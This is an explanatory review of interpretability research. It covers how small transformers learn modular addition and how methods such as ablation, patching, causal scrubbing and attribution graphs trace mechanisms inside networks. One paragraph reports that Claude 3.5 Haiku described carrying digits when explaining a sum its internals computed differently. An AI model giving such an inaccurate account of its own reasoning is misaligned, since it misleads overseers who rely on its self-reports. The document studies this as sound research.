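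Much of the evidence was observational. The numbers' embeddings contained only six frequencies, and the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. But Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct answer). Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Erasing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The ablations show that the network depends on these frequencies, but they don't establish how it carries out the multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues attributed to the attention and MLP layers together.

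### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared two in detail. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A, they replaced the attention weights with constants, so the attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both models learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

The algorithm they proposed for Model A starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

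½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle the network needs. All pairs with the same sum share a line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate minus that of its second is therefore about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)), and the same trick on rotated axes gives the matching sine. Absolute values are easy for these networks, whose non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the Clock, so the logits are

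|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends only on the difference between a and b. For example, with modulus 12 and w = 2π/12, each number is 30° further round the circle than the one before. For 8 + 6, the two points are at 240° and 180°. The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87. In the Pizza, the midpoint is at 210° and its distance from the centre is cos 30°, or about 0.87. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so 2 still has the highest logit, but it gets 0.87 and its neighbours get 0.75.

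For 1 + 7, the points are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The extra factor is then 0, so the Pizza gives every candidate a logit of 0 and its output doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the others. The same happens with 2 + 8, which has a different answer. The Clock still gives the correct answer to 1 + 7 its usual logit of 1.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the factor still falls to about 0.03 for the most distant pairs. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

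### Two metrics and an intervention

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two metrics. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logit for c responds to small changes in the two embeddings, Eₐ and E_b. It is the average, over a sample of triples (a, b, c), of the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂Eₐ, ∂Q/∂E_b), where Q is the logit for c given a and b.

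The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and s is 1. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the gradients generally differ. In the experiments, s was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

Distance irrelevance looks only at the logits of correct answers. For each difference d, one takes the standard deviation of these logits over all pairs with a − b = d. The metric is

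q = (average of these standard deviations) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In the Pizza algorithm, the difference between a and b determines the size of the correct logit. So q, which measures how much that logit varies among inputs with the same difference, should be near 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

Both metrics are observational, and distance irrelevance uses only outputs, so a verdict based on it is black-box attribution in the strict sense. Both metrics are less informative than the gap between the scores suggests. Much of Model A's high gradient symmetricity comes from its architecture, because constant attention feeds the MLP the sum of the two embeddings plus a direct copy of one of them. A perfect Clock would give all correct answers the same logit, so its distance irrelevance, q, would be 0/0. A high q in a real network means only that the variation in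 its logits does not follow a − b, which is evidence against the Pizza but does not confirm the Clock. Zhong and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They take low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

They also altered the networks with a procedure called circle isolation, keeping only the part of the embeddings that lay in a single plane, which left the network with one circle. Model A's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for certain values of a − b it fell to zero, as expected if the extra factor were affecting its output. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Keeping three circles restored Model A to 91.4% and Model B to 100%.

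With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Overlap between the two formulas could account for the Clock's 75%. If a network's logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly and the pairs were spread evenly round the circle, the Clock formula would still explain 8/π² of the variance, or about 81%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got the same 81% from artificial data, and they warn that variance explained alone does not distinguish the algorithms.

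### Changing the attention rate

To find out what leads a network to one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues made networks that were partway between Model A and Model B. They replaced each matrix of attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Setting α to 0 gives constant attention and setting it to 1 gives ordinary attention. They trained many one-layer transformers with α chosen at random. At low attention rates, the networks had the Pizza's signature on the two metrics, and at high rates they had the Clock's, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to make the switch.

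Randomizing α gives much better evidence about a training cause than comparing two finished models. Because α was random, it had no systematic connection with the seed or the data, so the change in signature is very likely an effect of α. However, the main results include only runs with perfect validation accuracy and circular embeddings. Only about 34% of the one-layer runs with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and non-circular networks appeared at low attention rates, so the filter may have removed different kinds of run at different values of α. The unfiltered results are noisier.

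A bigger limitation is that α stays in place after training. A network with constant attention can't use attention to multiply, however long it trains. The experiment therefore doesn't separate what the architecture can compute from what training leads it to learn. Separating them would require changing something present only during training, such as the data order.

Ordinary attention does not always produce a Clock either. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with α = 1 and needed only "several tries" to find one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by their criteria. They explain the overall pattern by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. The experiment shows what causes the signatures, so it is evidence about the algorithms only to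 the extent that the signatures identify them.

### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues' main check that the MLP doubles the angle was to run it on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how the MLP does this in transformers with constant attention. They found that most neurons have one dominant frequency and a phase φ, which determines the angle at which the neuron responds most strongly. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, such a neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its weight on the logit for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase.

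The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up narrow rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. To check this, write u for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), and the integral of ReLU(cos u) cos 2u over a full circle is ⅔. The part with the sine cancels out.

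In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also proved from the weights, without running every pair, that the error could not exceed 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The bound is loose, but it covers every input, and proving it required an account of what the individual neurons do. Of 151 networks with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency.

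Yip and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the complete logits of the main network. The Clock formula had an R² of 0.98 and the Pizza formula 0.86. Someone who saw only the logits would have concluded that this network used the Clock algorithm, even though its attention was constant and its neurons carried out the Pizza calculation.

The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to

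−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 1 + 7 modulo 12, −cos(w(a − b)) is −cos 180°, or 1. The second term therefore favours the right answer most strongly where the first term fails, and the total depends much less on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues had found similar extra circles in Model A, but removing them only lowered its accuracy to 99.7%. They suggested that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, had made these circles unimportant by the end. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, which might explain why the two studies differ. Circle isolation also removes the extra circles, so the 99% fit to the Pizza formula describes a network without the parts that could have made its logits more like a Clock's.

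### A shared abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

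A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a similar method works. A neuron with frequency k responds to answers in one arc of its circle. These answers are close together on that circle but usually scattered in ordinary counting order. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different scattered sets, and the correct answer is the one in all the sets.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n. McCracken and colleagues proved that the correct logit beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own size, with probability at least ρ, if

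m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough for n = 59, a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%. Earlier studies found between three and seven in comparable networks. The number should grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports this growth at nearly the same rate in networks with constant and ordinary attention.

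McCracken and colleagues also intervened on networks with one to four layers, replacing the neurons' values with the best-fitting combinations of sine waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, each replacement was the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with no product terms.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different and still fit the shared description, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The description leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it can't be used to predict which sums a network will answer with the least confidence.

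### Are the representations the same?

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the architectures Zhong and colleagues compared learn equivalent internal representations, and that the Clock algorithm as originally described does not occur in practice.

Their theorem concerns the values that first-layer neurons compute before applying ReLU. It assumes that each neuron with a given frequency computes

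N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are its phases for the two inputs. It also assumes that φ and ψ follow the same distribution across training runs, and that this distribution is not limited to a few separate values. If φ = ψ in every neuron, then

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All the neurons are then mixtures of the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotting these two numbers for every input pair gives points that fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons are mixtures of four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

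The neurons do not receive cos(w(a + b)) in either case, as they would if attention had already added the angles. The theorem rules out this input only because it assumes that each neuron adds a function of a to a function of b. The proof is simple, but whether the theorem applies to trained networks depends almost entirely on whether they satisfy this assumption.

To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that place them side by side. For each neuron, they found the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the phases are equal, this pair should lie on the line a = b after adjusting for the neuron's frequency. Most neurons in both kinds of transformer were near this line, while those in the side-by-side MLPs were widely scattered.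 On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02–0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side MLPs by 0.17–0.20.

They also examined the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the group of neurons they plotted from each model, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. This is a problem for the original account, which was based partly on one of these networks.

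Other results in the same paper are evidence against this. Gradient symmetricity still differed between the two kinds of transformer by 0.78 on the same measure, which the paper's table lists as a "very strong difference". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that they are "very close to each other under all metrics". Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also contained a term in a + b, which suggests that attention does some multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had likewise found that two of their network's four attention heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines.

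The disc and the asymmetric gradients can both be real. The disc describes what the neurons compute for the 3,481 actual pairs, while the gradients measure what would happen if an embedding moved slightly, to a position that no number occupies. Two networks can give the same outputs for all the actual pairs and still respond differently to these small shifts.

### Where the multiplication happens

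If attention does little of the multiplying, the MLP must do the rest, which ReLU makes possible. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for the torus case. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with independent random phases φ and ψ, and applies ReLU. Its weight to the output c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. Averaged over the random phases, the logit is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula, with no factor that depends on a − b. A network can therefore produce the Clock's outputs without multiplying anything before the ReLU.

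Two results that seem to conflict could both hold if ReLU creates products of sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their neurons' activations after ReLU with formulas that contained such products, and the loss rose by only 3%. McCracken and colleagues could replace the values of first-layer neurons before ReLU with sums that contained no products.

The remaining factual dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues wrote that the Clock depends on attention to multiply. The evidence from the wide networks in the later studies is against this claim, and the successful replacement of first-layer neurons is stronger evidence than the shape of a plot. The smaller networks where Zhong and colleagues saw the transition are a less clear case, because they found that wider networks favour the Pizza, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used twice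 as many MLP neurons and different training settings.

### When are two algorithms the same?

The rest of the disagreement is about what to count as the same algorithm. The answer for constant and ordinary attention changes with the criterion:

| What two networks must share | Are constant and ordinary attention the same? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes |
| A strategy of combining a few frequencies (McCracken and colleagues) | Yes |
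| The shape of first-layer representations (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Nearly always |
| How correct logits depend on a − b (Zhong and colleagues) | Often not, but the two groups overlap |
| How logits respond to small changes in embeddings | Usually not, but the two groups overlap |

Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its pattern of outputs rather than by the circuit that produces it. By that definition, the main network that Yip and colleagues studied looks more like a Clock, although its neurons double the angle of a midpoint. Someone who defines algorithms by their intermediate steps would call it a Pizza with a correction. Both descriptions fit the measurements, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right.

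The disagreement continued in 2026. Sager and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms, and count two networks as using the same one if they share the Clock's Fourier-based computation. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. One change to the learning rule raised the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256, which they describe as a larger circuit for the same algorithm. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network in their main comparison, and they conclude that none used the Pizza.

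That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply as the Clock was first said to. Their MLPs received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks with that arrangement. A torus also leads to logits that don't depend on a − b, so the high scores are consistent with either account.

The best criterion depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums the network will perform worst on also requires knowing whether its logits depend on a − b and whether a second frequency compensates. Predicting the effect of damaging its attention layer requires knowing whether attention or the MLP does the multiplying. An experimenter could test this by fixing the attention weights of a trained Clock network at their average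 values. The network should lose most of its ability to add if attention does the multiplying, and keep most of it if the MLP does.

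## How do experiments trace the causal pathway inside a network?

The simplest experiment on an internal causal pathway is ablation, such as fixing a network's attention weights at their averages. This can show that a network needs its attention layer for addition, but not what the layer contributes. Researchers investigate that by replacing activations with values from other inputs. The strictest methods check every step of a proposed algorithm at once.

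### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a number m that measures the behaviour, such as accuracy.
2. Run the network normally and record m.
3. Run it again on the same prompts, but replace the component's output with a stand-in that carries no information about the current prompt.
4. Report the effect, m(normal) − m(ablated).

A large effect is evidence that the network's performance on these prompts depends on the component, but it doesn't show what information the component carries. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another component may have taken over.

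Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, its average output, or its output on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling). Zero may be a value the component never produces, in which case later layers receive an input unlike any in training. The average can have the same problem. For example, if a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

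Choosing between setting a component to zero and resampling its value can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a network trained with dropout, which sets components to zero at random, learns to use component C whenever component B is zero. Setting B to zero then has little effect, even though the network normally relies on B. Resampling gives B a plausible but wrong value, which doesn't trigger the switch to C, so performance falls and reveals the dependence on B.

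### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what a component contributes by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the natural next word "John". Researchers usually measure the logit difference D, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

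1. Run the network on the original and the altered prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. To test restoration, run the altered prompt again with one activation overwritten by its value from the original prompt.
3. To test corruption, run the original prompt again with that activation overwritten by its value from the altered prompt.
4. Calculate how far each patch moves D from one prompt's value towards the other's.

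For restoration, the effect is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered).

If D is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the altered prompt and 2 after the patch, the patch restored 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. For a patch that corrupts rather than restores, the numerator is D_original − D_patched.

Restoring this activation tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer while the rest of the network processes the altered prompt. Corrupting it tests whether the network needs its original value. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one does little. If the network needs both heads, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring one does little. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss important components.

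Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both versions of the Mary and John sentence call for a name, so patching a component that makes the model produce a name rather than, say, "the" would have no effect in either direction.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching an activation affects everything that later depends on it. Path patching narrows the test to one connection, from a sender to a receiver:

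1. Save the activations from both prompts.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt. Hold the other attention heads at their original values, so that the change can't reach the receiver through them.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let the rest of the network respond.
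5. Measure the change in D.

A change supports the claim that the sender affects the output through this receiver.

The best-known use of the method is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely.

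Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found a few "name movers", which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it. They then patched the paths into the name movers and found heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Those heads depend on others that detect the repetition. The model thus finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and copies the other one. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

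They then tested the circuit as a whole in three ways:

- **Faithfulness.** They replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.
- **Completeness.** They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For many sets of heads they did, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed widely.
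- **Minimality.** For each head in the circuit, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter, and found one.

The completeness failures mean the circuit leaves out something the model can use. Some of what it leaves out is backup, since removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only about 5%. The 87% also has a narrow meaning, because the averages came from sentences with the same templates and so kept whatever leads the model to predict a name next. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

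### Interchange interventions

In path patching, the algorithm is the researcher's interpretation of the results. An interchange intervention starts with an algorithm and tests whether one of its variables corresponds to a particular part of the network:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones.
2. Propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to certain activations.
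3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it would have on the source.
4. Run the network on the base, and give the matching activations the values they have on the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

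The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers perfectly, using one hidden layer of three neurons. The hypothesis is that the network computes (x + y) + z and that a particular neuron holds x + y. The base input is [1, 3, 5], which adds up to 9, and the source input is [4, 5, 6], which adds up to 15. The value of x + y is 4 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing the base's value with the source's in the hypothesized algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then runs the network on [1, 3, 5] with the neuron set to its value from [4, 5, 6].

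The sum 14 is the right answer for neither input, which makes it a demanding prediction. If the rest of the network supplies whatever the neuron doesn't, other hypotheses mostly predict other sums:

| What the neuron holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| y | 11 |
| x, or y + z | 12 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

On ordinary inputs, every row of the table would give the same answers. One pair of inputs can't distinguish x from y + z, and a single match might be luck, so the experimenter needs many pairs. A match also tests only the variable the experimenter swapped. To check that another neuron holds z, they would swap that neuron and look for 1 + 3 + 6 = 10.

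If every such test succeeds for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. Geiger and colleagues show that ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing fit this framework, and that path patching is a series of nested interchange interventions. Real networks rarely score 100%, so researchers report how good the approximation is. A network can score low on these interventions even if it answers every ordinary test correctly.

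Researchers who can retrain a network can also reward it for answering 14 under the swap. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this pushes the network towards the desired structure while it still learns from ordinary data.

### From neurons to directions

The adder was easy because one neuron held x + y. Suppose instead that a network spreads the same information over two neurons. Write s for x + y, and let

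n₁ = s + 2z and n₂ = 2s − z, with output (3n₁ + n₂)/5 = s + z.

On [1, 3, 5] the neurons' values are (14, 3), and on [4, 5, 6] they are (21, 12). Swapping only n₁ gives an output of 13.2, swapping only n₂ gives 10.8, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is 14, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network never computes x + y.

The pair of neurons encodes the variable s along a direction. Raising s by 1 moves their activations by (1, 2), and raising z by 1 moves them by (2, −1), at right angles. The experimenter should therefore change only the part of the activations that lies along (1, 2). The two runs differ by (7, 9), and the projection of this difference onto (1, 2) is (5, 10). Adding this projection to (14, 3) gives (19, 13), and the output is (57 + 13)/5 = 14.

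In general, the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where h is the vector of activations and P projects onto the chosen direction or set of directions. Nobody knows the right directions in advance for a real network, so distributed alignment search learns them. It leaves the network's weights alone and uses gradient descent to adjust P until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

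This extends causal abstraction to networks that don't have a separate neuron for each variable, which seems to include most language models. But such a flexible search can also find directions that produce the right output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The researcher also still has to choose the algorithm and the layer.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis together, including its claims about which parts of the network don't matter. Its rule is that an activation may be replaced by any other that the hypothesis treats as equivalent:

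1. Draw the algorithm as a graph, and assign each step to a component of the network.
2. Pick an input. Starting from the output and working backwards, give each component in the graph an activation from a different input for which its step has the same result.
3. Give every other component an activation from a random input.
4. Repeat for many inputs, and calculate the loss of the scrubbed network.
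5. Report the share of loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal).

Here L_shuffled is the network's loss when the correct labels are shuffled at random. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should not raise the loss, so the score should be about 100%.

The method's developers tested it on a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. A string balances if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before its partner opens, so (()) balances and )( does not. Their first hypothesis was that two attention heads check the counts and a third checks the order, and it recovered 88% of the loss. They then refined the hypothesis to say that the first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, which raised the score to 93%. When they added more detailed claims about how the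 network represents this information, the score fell to 72%.

These percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. The network is so confident that shuffling the labels raises its loss to 4.30, so a hypothesis can recover most of that loss and still predict poorly. About 26% of the strings balance, and a model that always gave a 26% probability of balancing would have a loss of 0.57. The first hypothesis, at 88%, has a loss of about 0.53, barely lower. At 72%, the loss is about 1.2, much worse than the constant guess. One reasonable reply is that the scrubbed network is still confident and usually right, so a few bad errors account for most of its loss. But that makes loss recovered hard to interpret without a simple baseline for comparison.

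The 88% score also did not show that the first hypothesis had left out a check. Most strings that have equal counts but start incorrectly are rare enough, or similar enough to the rest, that swapping them in does limited damage. A hypothesis can therefore score well under scrubbing even if it names a feature that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

### Attribution graphs

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both need a hypothesis to test. For a large language model, it is often unclear what hypothesis to propose, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate hypotheses one prompt at a time. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each learned feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the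 MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the model's MLP outputs with few features active at once.
2. For one prompt, replace the MLPs with these features. Fix the attention weights at their values from the original run, and add error terms that make up for whatever the features miss. The result is a "local replacement model".
3. Draw an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t, with strength aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection.
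4. Discard the edges and features with little influence on the output, then group and label the rest by hand.
5. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention weights and the factor that rescales each layer's input makes the third step possible. Each feature's input then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the edges into that feature add up exactly to its input.

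The contributions in an attribution graph add up exactly in the replacement model, which is a different network from the original. Error terms guarantee that its output on the chosen prompt equals the original's. Without them, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easiest. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A single link in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of links.

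### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main parallel paths. The first approximated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second determined the final digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combined to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the features that link a pair of inputs to a result "lookup tables", because the model seems to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

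Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph contains no carrying step. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of feature as the first, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the mismatch. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This is plausible, but researchers can't test it with a graph of a finished model.

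The experiments on the original model cover only some of the graph:

| Link in the graph | Test in the original model |
|---|---|
| Final digits of the inputs to the answer | Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, and suppressing "ends in 9" changed it to 91 |
| Rough sizes of the inputs to the rough size of the sum | Suppressing the input features weakened this path and left the final-digit path alone |
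| The "6 + 9" lookup features to the answer | Suppressing them spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers |
| Strengths of individual edges within a group | None: these belong to the replacement model |
| How attention finds the right numbers to read | None: the graph omits this, and the experiments kept attention fixed |

The most striking result is the 98 in the first row, which is what one would expect if the model had used 9 + 9 for the final digit. It isn't a precise confirmation, because by the same reasoning suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed features by setting them to the negative of their usual values, which is a stronger change than removing them. They warn against reading much into such patterns in the answers.

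Measurements of intermediate features need even more care, because the experiments hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Features before that layer are therefore bound to respond as the graph predicts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's final output as their most important evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a more specific prediction in a separate experiment. The "6 + 9" features were also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which the model correctly dated to 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is good evidence that the features perform the same addition in ordinary text as in arithmetic problems.

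Schoolbook addition also predicts 1998, since 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does, so this result is not evidence against it. The evidence against carrying comes from the suppression experiments. In schoolbook addition the tens digit depends on the ones, but suppressing the final-digit features left the "sum is near 92" features mostly intact, so the model probably doesn't rely mainly on carrying for this problem. A weaker carrying step could still be hidden in the error terms, because the transcoder for this model had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

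The case is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups can now try more prompts because several have rebuilt the method for small open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe.

### Neurons, directions or learned features

Every graph depends on a choice of unit. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, alignment search uses directions, and attribution graphs use learned features. Learned features are usually easier to label than neurons, but they come from a second model that takes a lot of compute to train and may not compute things the same way as the original.

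Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made it much easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism. Training may encourage this omission, because a single feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than a chain of several features.

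Neurons are part of the original network, so they avoid this problem. Researchers had largely given up on them because so many respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them. Several groups challenged this in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and presented a circuit-tracing method based on them.

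That autumn, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. In one example, a car feature in an image model appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later neuron to read the combination back out, and Cammarata, who helped find the example, now points out that none does. From audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

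In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. To test a description, they ablated the neuron, then put back the activations that a second model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. Intervening this way is a better test than asking whether a label fits some highlighted text, because a description scores well only if it captures activity that matters to the model's output.

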